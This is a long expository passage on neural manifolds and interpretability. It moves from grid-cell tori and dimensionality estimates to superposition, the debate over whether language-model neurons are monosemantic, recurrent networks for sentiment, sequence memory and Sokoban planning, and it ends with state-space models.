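The repetition gives the manifold its shape. Suppose a rat runs along a line on which the pattern repeats every 50 centimetres. The population is in the same state at 10, 60 and 110 centimetres, so its states form a ring. On a floor, the pattern repeats in two directions, so describing the state takes two angles. Joining the opposite sides of one repeating tile gives a torus, the surface of a doughnut. The activity of one module therefore specifies the rat's position within a tile, but not which tile it is in.

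Gardner, Hermansen and colleagues (2022), in *Toroidal topology of population activity in grid cells*, found this shape in six modules from three rats. They reduced each module's activity to six principal components and used the growing balls to count holes. A torus has one connected surface, two separate circular holes and one enclosed cavity. All six modules matched this pattern while the rats explored an open box.

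The torus did not come from the shape of the box, which had a flat floor with edges. It also persisted on a track shaped like a wagon wheel, where the triangular firing patterns of individual cells became distorted. Nearly every cell fired at a single place on the torus, so tuning curves tile this manifold too. A cell's place on the torus moved by an average of 31.5 degrees between the box and the track, compared with 135.8 degrees when the researchers shuffled the cells.

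The torus was visible in five of the six modules during REM sleep and in four during slow-wave sleep. One module showed no torus in either state, perhaps because it had too few cells (only 72). The other module without a visible torus in slow-wave sleep did show one when the researchers analysed only cells that fire in bursts.

When the rat is awake, a network without internal loops could produce a torus from incoming signals about the rat's position. That explanation fits sleep less well, because the correlations among place cells in the hippocampus, a possible source of such signals, change during sleep while the torus remains. Gardner and colleagues conclude that connections within the network keep activity on the torus, though they do not rule out a contribution from outside signals.

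The details of those connections remain unknown. In *Modeled grid cells aligned by a flexible attractor* (2024), simulated networks with differently shaped attractors produced grid patterns with similar spacing and regularity. Di Sarra, Jha and Roudi (2025) analysed recordings and a simple model in *The role of oscillations in grid cells' toroidal topology*, and found that neural oscillations play a key role in making the torus appear in the data. The case for a torus attractor is good, but it lacks the stimulation experiments and connection map that support the fly's ring.

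### How many dimensions brain activity has

A simple task limits how many dimensions researchers can find in neural activity. With 32 images, for example, the average responses cannot span more than 31 dimensions, however many neurons are recorded. But this limit does not explain the ring or the torus. The mice in the ring study were moving freely, and *Uncovering 2-D toroidal representations in grid cell ensemble activity during 1-D behavior* (2024) reports a torus in mice that could only run forwards or backwards on a wheel, so the activity had more dimensions than the movement.

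In the eight-cell network, the ring's linear dimension is well above its intrinsic dimension of one. Across the eight states with the bump centred on each cell in turn, the first two principal components of the firing rates capture only 79 per cent of the variance. Four capture 98 per cent, and five capture all of it. If each cell fired only at its own preferred direction, we would need seven components, all with equal variance. A count of principal components therefore measures the linear dimension, not the number of variables the activity represents.

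Fadanni, Pacelli and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring neural manifolds across a wide range of intrinsic dimensions*, developed a way to estimate the number of variables instead. Their method examines many small neighbourhoods, where even a curved surface is nearly flat, and discards those that are still too curved. For points on a rolled-up two-dimensional sheet, it gave a dimension of 2.04, while the same estimator applied to the whole sheet gave 2.73.

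They then trained a recurrent network to respond in the direction of a stimulus. Its activity formed a curved cone, on which two variables, time and response angle, specify each state. A standard test for significant principal components found seven dimensions, while the new method gave 2.35. Across 20 simple tasks, most of the new method's estimates were between 2 and 4, and they varied less between training runs than the component counts did.

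A high component count could therefore come from a simple shape that bends through many dimensions. This possibility matters for the best-known evidence of high-dimensional activity, *High-dimensional geometry of population responses in visual cortex* (Stringer, Pachitariu and colleagues, 2019). In mice viewing natural images, the variance of the nth principal component was proportional to 1/n. If 2,800 components followed this rule exactly, the first ten would contain 34 per cent of the variance, but capturing 95 per cent would take about 1,800. Because there is no obvious cutoff, the same data can look fairly simple or very complicated, depending on how much of the variance is counted.

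Fadanni and colleagues reanalysed recordings of about 10,000 neurons from one of these mice, which had seen 2,800 images. They found no significant curvature and estimated the intrinsic dimension at 215 and 189 for the two recordings, so the high dimensionality does not seem to come from a simple curved shape. The method can fail on very uneven data, but its error on one such artificial dataset was an underestimate (17 dimensions instead of 40).

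Manley, Demas and colleagues (2024), in *Simultaneous, cortex-wide and cellular-resolution neuronal population dynamics reveal an unbounded scaling*, recorded a million neurons across the mouse cortex and found that dimensionality kept growing as they included more cells. Whether this happens depends partly on the measure. A common one is the participation ratio,

D = (Σλ)² / Σλ²

where the λs are the variances of the principal components. If N neurons each have a variance of 1 and the average squared correlation between two neurons is q, this becomes

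D = N / (1 + (N − 1)q)

With q = 0.01, D is about 50 for 100 neurons and 91 for 1,000, but it can never exceed 100. It has no such limit if q keeps falling as N grows.

The choice of neurons can make q fall. *The geometry and dimensionality of brain-wide activity* (2025) reports that the participation ratio levels off when researchers sample neurons at random, but can seem to grow without limit when they start with a cluster of similar neurons and widen the sample. Manley and colleagues used a different measure, so this may not fully explain their result. They also found that half the variance lay in 16 dimensions related to behaviour. The many other dimensions had no immediate link to the mice's behaviour, and recordings alone cannot show whether the brain uses them.

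## How mixed are the neurons of artificial networks?

Each cell in the eight-cell ring is easy to label because it has one preferred direction. One of the best-known neurons in an artificial network seemed impossible to label this way because it responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. It belongs to InceptionV1, a 2014 image-recognition model with around 10,000 neurons. Many researchers took such neurons as a sign that networks mix unrelated things, and much of the later work on features tried to undo the mixing. In October 2026, one of the researchers who had made this case argued that they had misread the evidence.

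### The car circuit

In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) tried to explain InceptionV1 through its neurons and the weights between them. Each neuron computes a weighted sum of activity in the previous layer and outputs zero if the sum is negative, a rule called ReLU (rectified linear unit). So if the previous layer's neurons are labelled with the features they detect, the weights show how a neuron combines those features. For example, one neuron detects cars by combining windows in the upper part of its view with wheels and car bodies in the lower part.

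In the next layer, the car feature seemed to spread over several neurons that mostly responded to dogs. Olah and colleagues suggested that this saves neurons. Cars and dogs rarely appear in the same place, so the same neurons could represent both, and a later layer could use their combined activity to distinguish the two. They called this superposition and hoped to "unfold" such neurons into pure features.

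### Five features in two dimensions

Nobody knows the true features of a real network, so Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, trained small networks on artificial features. The network compresses a list of features x into a shorter list h, then tries to rebuild it:

h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Each column of W is the direction for one feature, and b is a list of adjustable constants. Training minimises the squared error, with more weight on important features. When all the features were active most of the time, a network with five features and two dimensions stored only the two most important features, at right angles. As the features became sparser, it stored more of them, until all five had directions, arranged like the corners of a pentagon.

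To see why, suppose in a simplified version that every feature is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, and that all are equally important. The pentagon's directions are 72 degrees apart, so when one feature is active, its two neighbours read 0.31 and the other two read −0.81. Subtracting 0.31 from every reading leaves only the active feature above zero, and ReLU sets the rest to zero. Multiplying by 1.45 then restores the active feature to 1. The network can implement these steps with suitable values of b and the length of its directions. The reconstruction is perfect when at most one feature is active.

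It fails when two are active. Two neighbouring features each come out as 1.45, a total squared error of 0.4. Two features that are not neighbours cancel each other out, and the inactive feature between them reads 0.45, so the error is 2.2. The network could avoid this interference by storing two features perfectly and guessing p for the other three, which gives an average error of 3p(1 − p). The better choice depends on how often features are active:

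| Probability that a feature is active | Average error with two stored and three guessed | Average error with five in a pentagon |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.030 | 0.0013 |
| 0.1 | 0.27 | 0.11 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.51 |

For small p, the error from guessing is proportional to p, while the error from sharing is proportional to p², because sharing causes errors only when two features are active at once. In this example, sharing is better when each feature is active less than about a quarter of the time.

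The ReLU is essential because it lets the network filter out the interference. Elhage and colleagues found that without it, a linear network stores only as many features as it has dimensions. They also trained small networks to compute absolute values in superposition, and suggested from this that real networks might be noisy simulations of much larger, sparser ones. These experiments show that superposition can arise in ordinary training. But the researchers chose the features and made them sparse, so the experiments cannot show whether superposition caused the odd neurons in InceptionV1. Elhage and colleagues themselves thought it "very unclear" what would generalise to real networks.

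### From dictionaries to circuits

If a real network does simulate a larger one, a sparse autoencoder might recover it. The underlying idea is older than language models. *From superposition to sparse codes* (Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues, 2025) traces it through years of work on word embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words. In a 2015 study, people tried to spot the word that did not belong in a group. They were right 57 per cent of the time when the groups came from the embeddings' original axes and 71 per cent when they came from a sparse version. Sparse autoencoders rely on additivity. In one example from the paper, an image model's activity for an elephant plus its activity for a pink ball was close to its activity for a picture of both.

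In 2023, Anthropic's *Towards Monosemanticity* applied a sparse autoencoder to a one-layer language model and scored the interpretability of neurons and features on a scale up to 14. The median neuron scored 0, meaning the rater could not form any hypothesis about it, while the median feature scored 12. The next year, Anthropic extracted millions of features from Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model. When the researchers held a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge at a high value, the model brought up the bridge in answers to unrelated questions, which showed that the feature affected the model's output as well as fitting its activity.

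Features became most informative when researchers traced the connections between them. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic did this in Claude 3.5 Haiku, another commercial model. They used transcoders, which resemble sparse autoencoders but predict an MLP's output from its input. Replacing the MLPs with transcoders lets researchers see how much each feature contributes to later features and to the answer.

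When researchers asked a model for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for "capital" to produce "Austin". To test whether the model had instead memorised a direct link from Dallas to Austin, the researchers replaced the Texas features with California features from another prompt. The model then answered "Sacramento".

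This is the strongest case for features, because the circuit correctly predicted what an intervention would do. In the formula QAQᵀ, the researchers had found the directions in Q and some of the connections in A. But the connections held for one prompt at a time, and the method satisfactorily explained only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. It also took the attention patterns from the original model, so it could not explain why the model moved information from one token to another.

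Researchers at Anthropic have since developed a technique for finding the concepts a model is ready to put into words. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) reports that models can describe these concepts, change them on request and reason with them, but that much more automatic processing goes on underneath. A list of the concepts a model can name may therefore cover only a small part of what it computes.

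### Cammarata's second look

Nick Cammarata, who co-wrote *Zoom In*, argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that superposition was the wrong explanation for InceptionV1 and that researchers can study most neurons directly, without first training a second network.

Cammarata now reports that no later neuron reads the combination of dog neurons in which the car circuit seemed to store a car. Storing the car there would be useful only if later neurons could recover it, and Cammarata knows of no other published circuit that stores a feature this way and then recovers it. According to the news report *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), the cat-and-car neuron also has a simpler explanation, which is that it responds to a V shape shared by cat faces and car fronts.

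Cammarata also retrained InceptionV1 with architectural improvements that help deep layers learn, without changing its size or training data. In the last layer, almost none of the original model's neurons were easy to interpret, but 99 to 100 per cent of the new model's were. This is good evidence that the original neurons were not hard to interpret simply because there were too few of them. Versions across a 300-fold range of sizes gave a similar result. Smaller models had more general neurons, such as one for many kinds of car, while larger models had several neurons for specific kinds. The toy models suggest that small networks would instead pack unrelated features into the same neurons.

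For language models, the essay's main figures come from preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open model. The audits treat each neuron's positive and negative activity as two separate poles. About 90 per cent of the poles had one main job, often with small related offshoots. Another 7 per cent or so had two related jobs, and 2 to 4 per cent were not yet understood. By contrast, a project that Cammarata started at OpenAI found in 2023 that about 1.7 per cent of neurons were interpretable by its most generous measure. Better tools and newer models explain some of this difference.

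Cammarata calls the proposed mechanism recursive generalisation. During training, a neuron starts to detect things related to what it already detects. One neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". The resulting mixture looks arbitrary unless one knows this history. The explanation could easily become too flexible, because a determined researcher can find a link between almost any two things. Watching each new response develop from earlier ones is much better evidence than finding a link afterwards.

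The percentages depend on what counts as one job and on how much weak activity to include. A neuron for the *Titanic* also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines, which could count as one job or three. An automated tool listed unrelated jobs for this neuron as well, because it looked only at earlier text. In many of those cases, the neuron was detecting that the next word would be "boat". Cammarata treats the percentages as a rough guide and would rather not give a single score, but early readers wanted one.

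### Testing neurons by removing them

A label can fit a neuron well even if the neuron has little effect on the model, so several groups have looked at what neurons contribute. In many current models, a neuron's activity is a product of two readings of the vector h that enters the MLP:

a = SiLU(g · h) × (u · h)

Here g and u are fixed directions, and SiLU is close to zero for very negative inputs and close to its input for large positive ones. The first factor acts as a gate, and when the gate is open, the sign of the second factor determines which pole is active. The neuron then adds aw to the residual stream, where w is another fixed vector. These neurons are designed to multiply two factors, so they can respond to a combination of variables much as a nonlinear prefrontal neuron does.

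Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, a companion to Cammarata's essay. This mixture-of-experts model sends each token to a few of its many small MLPs. Setting the weakest 92.2 per cent of the neurons in those MLPs to zero for each token raised the model's loss, a measure of its prediction errors, by 2.9 per cent. They also had AI agents write descriptions of neurons, which a second model used to predict whether a neuron would fire in a passage, with 95 per cent accuracy. This was an easy test, though, because the comparison was with random text. A very rough description is enough to tell that a neuron for Colorado will fire on a passage about Denver and not on a recipe.

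The descriptions also passed two harder tests. In the first, a model simulated a neuron's strong activity from its description alone, and the simulation undid 73 per cent of the restorable damage caused by removing the neuron. In the second, a model used the descriptions to write texts that made neurons fire more strongly than anything in a sample of ten billion tokens. Tigges and colleagues still concede that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

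In a reply on LessWrong, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) questions how widely the sparsity result holds. The reply measures how many neurons each of 23 open models needs to keep the rise in loss within the same 2.9 per cent. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9 per cent in the smallest model to 21.5 per cent in the largest. But the largest model has 36 times as many neurons, so the number it needed for each token rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. The share also depends on which neurons are counted. Tigges and colleagues left one always-active MLP untouched in the model they tested. Ranking its neurons together with all the others raises the necessary share from 7.8 to 12 per cent.

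In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked at what neurons add to the residual stream. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct has inputs that look mixed, since it fires for both the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and the Gospel of John. But its output has one meaning, because it adds "John" in both cases.

Overall, neurons added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 per cent or fewer of the cases Shone and Dunlap sampled. This counts against arbitrary packing. A neuron's vector w never changes, so if one pole served both cars and dogs, it would tend to add something of both every time it fired. However, they interpreted the vectors with the technique Gurnee and colleagues had developed for concepts a model can put into words, so the figure could leave out content the model cannot name.

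Shone and Dunlap also found that single neurons steered models about as well as trained methods did. Neurons were usually worse than trained classifiers at detecting harmful text. In November 2025, the research group Transluce showed that circuits built from neurons can be both sparse and faithful to the model, as inneratom-ai acknowledges, so tracing a circuit does not always require a learned dictionary.

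### Where superposition could remain

Even if most neurons each represent one feature, the residual stream may still hold features in superposition. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects superposition in the residual stream but not in MLP neurons, arguing that superposition everywhere would create too much interference and that compression is much more necessary in the residual stream.

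Llama-3.1-8B has 14,336 neurons in each of its 32 layers, or about 459,000 in total, and all of them write to a residual stream with only 4,096 dimensions. At most 4,096 of their output vectors can be at right angles to one another, so if even a tenth of the neurons add something distinct, their directions have to overlap. Sparse autoencoders and steering vectors are often applied to the residual stream, where this overlap could still make them necessary.

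A neuron can also be polysemantic without any superposition. Suppose a network represents two features, a and b, with two neurons whose activities are a + b and a − b. Both neurons respond to both features, but there are as many neurons as features and the two directions are at right angles. A rotation would separate the features perfectly. Neurons may also mix variables because the computation needs the mixture. For example,

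xy = ¼(x + y)² − ¼(x − y)²

so a network can multiply two numbers with neurons that respond to their sum and their difference. Someone who varied only x and then only y would find that each neuron responds to both, and might try to untangle them. This would discard the very combinations that the multiplication uses.

Sometimes a neuron looks mixed because we lack the concept for what it tracks. A neuron that tracked entropy would become more active when a gas warmed up and also when two gases mixed. To someone who had not studied thermodynamics, it would seem to respond to two unrelated things. The V shape in InceptionV1 may be a simple case of this.

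### What counts as a feature

The dispute about neurons is partly about the word "feature". Elhage and colleagues considered several definitions and wrote their paper with one in mind, that a feature is a property that would have its own neuron in a sufficiently large network. Cammarata's retrained models fit this definition in one respect, since the larger versions have more specific neurons. But when a general car neuron splits into several specific ones in a larger model, it is unclear whether the small model had one feature or many.

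Lewis Smith, a researcher at Google DeepMind, questions whether features of any kind could fully explain a network. In *The "strong" feature hypothesis could be wrong* (2024), Smith accepts the weak form of the linear representation hypothesis, that many concepts have directions. But finding many features doesn't establish the strong form, that there is nothing else in the network. A network might also have tacit knowledge, which shows in how it processes information but has no corresponding state.

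The philosopher Daniel Dennett gave a well-known example of such knowledge, in which a programmer said that a rival's chess program "thinks it should get its queen out early". The description was accurate and useful for predicting the program's moves, but nothing inside the program represented that rule. Similarly, no direction in the two-neuron circuit's activity represents its threshold.

Chris Olah, who led the work on *Zoom In* and is now at Anthropic, takes a broader view of what a feature can be. In *What is a Linear Representation? What is a Multidimensional Feature?* (2024), Olah argues that linearity requires only two things. Features combine by addition, and a feature becomes more intense by scaling up. It does not require each feature to have a single direction. We can write this as

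h ≈ α₁φ₁(θ₁) + α₂φ₂(θ₂) + …

where α is again the strength of a feature and θ is its position on a manifold. An ordinary feature has a φ that never changes. A multidimensional feature has one that varies with θ, such as φ(θ) = (cos θ, sin θ) for an angle. The ring of head-direction cells could then be one feature with a strength and an angle, rather than a large collection of features for different directions.

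This definition accommodates the most obvious counterexamples to the linear representation hypothesis, but it also makes the hypothesis harder to refute, because a manifold can have almost any shape. Researchers can still test whether different features add together and whether scaling a feature changes only its intensity. Smith's objection still applies, because even a complete list of manifolds would not include the rule that moves the state along them. The definition also does not help a standard sparse autoencoder, whose atoms are fixed directions and can only approximate a curve in pieces.

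### From labels to a computation

Cammarata finds one main job for about 90 per cent of neuron poles. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center replied that researchers understand less than 0.01 per cent of the inner workings of top models, and Chris Potts of Stanford University called the essay little more than a hunch. Cammarata and Hilton could both be roughly right, because they are measuring different things. Someone could know the main job of most neurons and still not know how those neurons work together to produce a model's output.

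If a neuron is legible, we can tell when the model adds a particular vector to the residual stream. The neuron's weights show which earlier directions excite it and which later neurons its output could affect, so neurons are a good starting point for tracing a circuit. Tigges and colleagues use these connections to work out a neuron's role, rather than relying only on the texts that activate it.

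A neuron's label alone does not show how removing the neuron would affect the model. Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons. These neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact, so a researcher could interpret each one's part in the process, but no single neuron contained the answer. With 286,000 neurons active for one token, interpreting them individually would still leave most of the work of explaining how the model produces its answer.

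A label also describes a neuron's behaviour only on the text that researchers have tried. As in the brain, a neuron with one known function may have others that nobody has tested for. This matters because one original aim of interpretability, as testingthewaters (2026) points out in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, was to explain and anticipate problematic behaviour in unexpected situations.

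The labels also don't cover the whole transformer, since its neurons are all in the MLPs. Attention determines which earlier tokens a layer draws on, and two models with identically labelled neurons could route information between tokens differently.

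## Recurrent networks that track sentiment, store sequences and plan

A recurrent network carries information forward in a single state, with no attention mechanism for looking back at earlier tokens. The same weights update that state at every step, so researchers can search the network for fixed points, as they did with the colour and motion network. Transformers have since replaced recurrent networks in most language work, but the sentiment studies from 2019 and 2020 are unusually complete, because the researchers could compare a short description of the dynamics with everything the network did.

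### A running score for reviews

In *Reverse engineering recurrent networks for sentiment classification reveals line attractor dynamics* (2019), Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues trained four kinds of recurrent network to judge whether a review was positive or negative. They mostly analysed an LSTM (long short-term memory network) trained on Yelp reviews. The activity of its individual neurons looked impossible to interpret, but two or three principal components captured about 90 per cent of the variance in its state.

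The researchers found about 500 approximate fixed points, which lay along a curve. Words such as "amazing" pushed the state towards one end of the curve, words such as "horrible" pushed it towards the other, and neutral words hardly moved it. The curve was therefore a line attractor, and the state's position along it was a running score of the review's sentiment.

To see how long one word affects the score, suppose the word pushes the state by i, and let s be the selection vector. After k more tokens, the word's contribution to the score is

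λᵏ(s · i)

where λ is the eigenvalue of the slowest-fading pattern. (In a network that moves in steps, a pattern that never fades has an eigenvalue of 1, not 0.) In the LSTM, this pattern had a time constant of about 1,000 tokens, so λ was about 0.999. The average Yelp review is about 175 words long, and 0.999¹⁷⁵ is 0.84, so the first word still has most of its effect at the end. The next two patterns had time constants of about 100 tokens and would keep only 17 per cent.

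On this account, the network mostly counts positive and negative words. If so, a bag-of-words model, which adds up a fixed score for each word and ignores word order, should do nearly as well. It classified 93.4 per cent of Yelp reviews correctly, compared with 95.1 per cent for the LSTM and 95.8 per cent for the best recurrent network. On IMDB film reviews, it was more accurate than all four recurrent networks.

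The linear description predicted the LSTM's next state well, with an error of around 10 per cent. But the errors accumulated over a whole review, and the linearised network classified reviews much less accurately than the original. A linear model trained from scratch was only about 3 per cent worse than the LSTM, so the task requires little beyond addition. The remaining gap on Yelp suggested that the better networks also used word order.

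### How "not" changes the next word

Maheswaranathan and Sussillo (2020), in *How recurrent networks implement contextual processing in sentiment analysis*, looked for that missing part in the best Yelp network, a GRU (gated recurrent unit). When they shuffled the words in each review, its accuracy fell by about 4 per cent, to nearly that of a bag-of-words model.

They found that words such as "not" and "extremely" push the state off the line attractor. While it is away from the line, other words affect the score differently. A simplified version has two variables, the score c and a displacement m away from the line:

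c(t+1) = c(t) + (1 + m(t))v

m(t+1) = 0.79m(t) + q

Here v is a word's own sentiment and q is its push away from the line. Suppose "good" has v = 1 and q = 0, and "not" has v = 0 and q = −2. After "not", m is −2, so "good" changes the score by (1 − 2) × 1 = −1. If a neutral word comes between them, m shrinks to −1.58 and "good" changes the score by only −0.58. With three neutral words in between, the change is about zero. For "extremely", q could be 1, which would double the effect of the next word.

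In the real network, two directions captured 96.2 per cent of the variance in these displacements, which faded with average time constants of 2.6 and 4.3 tokens. Negators and intensifiers pushed the state to different parts of the same plane. This plane did not appear in the top two principal components, although those contained most of the overall variance. The researchers found it only by looking for words that changed the network's response to later words.

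After every token, they then removed the part of the state that lay in this plane. The effects of context disappeared, but the network still added up positive and negative words. They also used what they had learned to improve a bag-of-words model. They let about 400 modifiers change the scores of the words that followed, and gave extra weight to words near the beginning and end of a review. The model's accuracy rose from 93.57 to 95.63 per cent, recovering about 90 per cent of the GRU's advantage. This is strong evidence that the description is nearly complete for this task.

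A list of features could include one direction for sentiment and two for modifiers, but it would leave out the product m × v, through which "not" reverses "good", and the rate at which this reversal fades.

The same kind of mechanism can handle more than two categories. *Interpretability of the Intent Detection Problem* gives the general rule that, with N categories, the attractors form a shape with N − 1 dimensions. Two categories give a line and three give a triangle, where position records the evidence for each category.

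### A code that uses size instead of direction

A line attractor still has a direction for sentiment. In *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024) found a code in which direction alone does not identify what a network has stored. They trained GRUs to read up to nine random symbols, from a set of 30, and repeat them in order. The smallest networks represented a symbol's position by the size of its contribution to the state. The researchers call this an onion representation because the network has to peel off one layer to reach the next.

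Take two symbols, A = (1, 0) and B = (0, 1), and multiply the first symbol in a sequence by 1, the second by 0.4 and the third by 0.4² = 0.16. The network stores ABA as

(1, 0) + 0.4(0, 1) + 0.16(1, 0) = (1.16, 0.40)

To read the sequence back, it outputs the symbol with the largest value, A, and subtracts A, leaving (0.16, 0.40). B is now the largest, so it outputs B and subtracts 0.4B, leaving (0.16, 0). The last symbol is A. This works for sequences of any length, up to the limits of numerical precision, because the later contributions (0.4 + 0.16 + 0.064 + …) never add up to more than 0.67. Any factor below one half would work.

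The eight possible sequences of three symbols have these states:

| Sequence | First neuron | Second neuron |
|---|---|---|
| BBB | 0 | 1.56 |
| BBA | 0.16 | 1.40 |
| BAB | 0.40 | 1.16 |
| BAA | 0.56 | 1.00 |
| ABB | 1.00 | 0.56 |
| ABA | 1.16 | 0.40 |
| AAB | 1.40 | 0.16 |
| AAA | 1.56 | 0 |

The two activities always add up to 1.56, so all eight states lie on a straight line. Down the table, the second symbol changes from B to A, back to B, and then to A again, so no weighted sum of the two activities with a single threshold can identify it.

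This is why the onion code counts against the strong linear representation hypothesis, in which size shows only how strongly a concept is present. Here "A in first place" and "A in second place" share a direction and differ only in size. Allowing features to be manifolds does not solve the problem if scaling a feature is still supposed to change only its intensity. A sparse autoencoder could rebuild every state in the table from one atom for A and one for B. For ABA, their strengths would be 1.16 and 0.40, which look like a lot of A and a little B. Recovering the order would also require the subtraction rule.

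Csordás and colleagues tested the code by changing one stored symbol. To turn the second symbol of ABA into A, we would add 0.4(A − B) = (0.4, −0.4), which gives (1.56, 0), the state for AAA. In the trained networks, the researchers learned a vector for each symbol and a scale for each position, then checked whether the network repeated the edited sequence. They compared this with two linear interventions, which looked for a separate subspace for each position or for each pair of neighbouring symbols. The following table shows how often each intervention worked, in per cent:

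| Intervention | 64 neurons | 128 neurons | 256 neurons | 512 neurons | 1,024 neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subspace for each position | 0 | 1 | 18 | 91 | 100 |
| Subspace for each pair | 1 | 54 | 97 | 100 | 100 |
| Onion | 87 | 89 | 91 | 95 | 94 |

The onion intervention also works in the large networks, which do have separate subspaces, so its success alone does not prove that a network uses an onion code. The case is much stronger for the small networks because both linear interventions failed there. A test with probes (small models trained to read information out of a network's state) strengthens it further. In networks with 64 neurons, a linear probe that had to read the whole sequence at once was right 1 per cent of the time, and a nonlinear one 4 per cent. A probe that peeled off one symbol at a time was right 97 per cent of the time.

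The solution depends on feedback as well as size. Each network received the symbol it had just produced as its next input, which let it subtract that symbol. When the researchers removed this feedback, networks with 64 neurons learned separate subspaces for pairs of symbols instead.

The code also suits only a narrow kind of memory, since a network must remove the first four symbols before it can read the fifth. Csordás and colleagues did not look for the code in a language model, but they argue that it could occur there because language models represent a very large number of features in a fairly small residual stream. The onion code shows that ordinary training can produce networks that violate the strong hypothesis, but not yet that this happens in large models.

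### Plans in Sokoban

In the puzzle game Sokoban, a player pushes boxes around a walled grid until each one is on a target. Boxes cannot be pulled, so one bad push can make a level unsolvable. Researchers have studied a recurrent network that learned the game by trial and error, without a built-in model of how moves change the board. The network runs its three layers three times before each move. Each layer has 32 channels, each with one value for every square of the board.

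In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) trained linear probes to predict what would happen on each square, such as the direction the player would next push a box off it. Together, the predictions formed connected routes from boxes to targets. These plans grew forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. They also became more accurate when the researchers made the player stand still for five moves, which gave the network 15 extra rounds of computation.

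To test whether the network used the plans, the researchers built levels with a short route and a long one. They added the probes' directions to the activity on certain squares to make the network take the long route. In the third layer, this worked in 98.8 per cent of attempts for the player's route and 80.6 per cent for a box's route. Random directions of similar size worked in 27.8 per cent of attempts for the player's route and 4.1 per cent for a box's.

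In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) found that they could read the plan in a network of the same design without probes. For example, some channels are active on the squares from which a box will later move right. Of the 96 channels, 59 carried plans for boxes, the player or both, although 29 of these mixed several directions. They could not label 21 of the other channels.

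They tested the labels by stopping channels from carrying information from one step to the next. Blocking the 59 path channels this way lowered the share of levels solved by 57.6 per cent, compared with 10.5 per cent for the other 37 channels. Part of the difference comes from there being more path channels, but blocking a random 37 of them still lowered the share by 41.3 per cent. Editing the player's movement channels directly also changed its next move more reliably (53.2 against 20.7 per cent) than editing along the direction of a probe, which had given weight to channels that merely correlated with the plan.

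Because the channels have clear labels, the weights between them can be interpreted too. Suppose a box is on square 1 of a corridor and its target is on square 6. The network first activates the "right" channel on square 1 and on square 5, next to the target. One set of weights copies this activity one square forwards, and another copies it one square backwards. The first round of copying activates squares 2 and 4, and the second activates square 3, which completes the route.

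Other weights let a route turn, but these are weaker, so routes continue straight when they can. Walls produce negative activity, which spreads back along a blocked route and erases it. If two directions are both active on one square, they inhibit each other until only one stays active, much like the two neurons in the choice circuit. When the researchers removed the connections between the "down" and "right" channels, two equally good routes both stayed active.

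The network usually picks the shorter of two routes, but no channel represents a route's length. Taufeeque and colleagues showed this by starting the network with two partly built routes, one of 13 squares and one of 7, each missing two squares. The network chose the longer one. When the longer route was missing three squares and the shorter two, it chose the shorter. The network normally picks short routes because it finishes building them first. A complete list of channel labels would describe the plan on every square but would not explain this preference, which comes from how fast plans grow.

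The researchers also used the mechanism to improve the network. On large boards, activity faded before the network completed a route. Multiplying the state-update weights by 1.2 increased the largest board on which the network could solve one type of zigzag level from 15 × 15 to 25 × 25 squares. Stronger scaling could make the activity chaotic.

This explanation goes further than the circuits that researchers traced in Claude 3.5 Haiku, because it describes weights that act in every level and not just the influences behind one answer. Four more networks, trained from different starting weights, developed the same main parts. The explanation is still incomplete, since Taufeeque and colleagues cannot explain when the network switches from one box to another, or why a small, apparently irrelevant change to a wall sometimes changes the plan. The network's plans were also easier to find because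 each of its channels is a map of the board, which a language model doesn't have.

### Dynamics that several tasks share

In the Sokoban network, the same weights extend every plan. In *Flexible multitask computation in recurrent networks utilizes shared dynamical motifs*, Driscoll, Shenoy and Sussillo (2024) found similar reuse across different tasks. They trained each network on 15 tasks, such as remembering a direction and later responding towards it or away from it. They use the term "dynamical motif" for a reusable piece of dynamics, such as a ring attractor or a decision boundary.

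Finding a ring attractor in two tasks does not show that it is the same one. The researchers therefore changed the input gradually from one task to the other,

u = (1 − α)u₁ + αu₂

with α going from 0 to 1 in small steps, and tracked the fixed points. For several memory tasks, the ring moved smoothly through state space without breaking up, so the tasks shared it. For two tasks with little in common, the relevant fixed point jumped to a different place. Such a jump is weaker evidence than a smooth path, because a different route between the two inputs might have avoided it.

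Much larger networks also shared motifs, so a shortage of neurons does not explain the sharing. When neural activity could not be negative, different motifs tended to use different clusters of neurons. Silencing one cluster harmed tasks that needed a delayed response and left others intact. When activity could be negative, similar groupings existed but did not align with individual neurons. A motif can therefore be a useful unit of description even when single neurons are hard to label.

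### State-space language models

Recurrence has returned to language modelling in state-space models, of which the best known is Mamba. *Eigenvalues as a Metric for Memory Dynamics in Sequence Models* (2025) writes their update as

h(t) = Λ(t)h(t−1) + B(t)u(t)

where h is the state, u is the input for the current token, Λ determines how much of the old state remains and B determines how the input enters. In Mamba, Λ is diagonal, so each number in the state fades at its own rate λ. Researchers had to search for the slow patterns in the sentiment networks, but here they can calculate the rates directly from the weights and the input.

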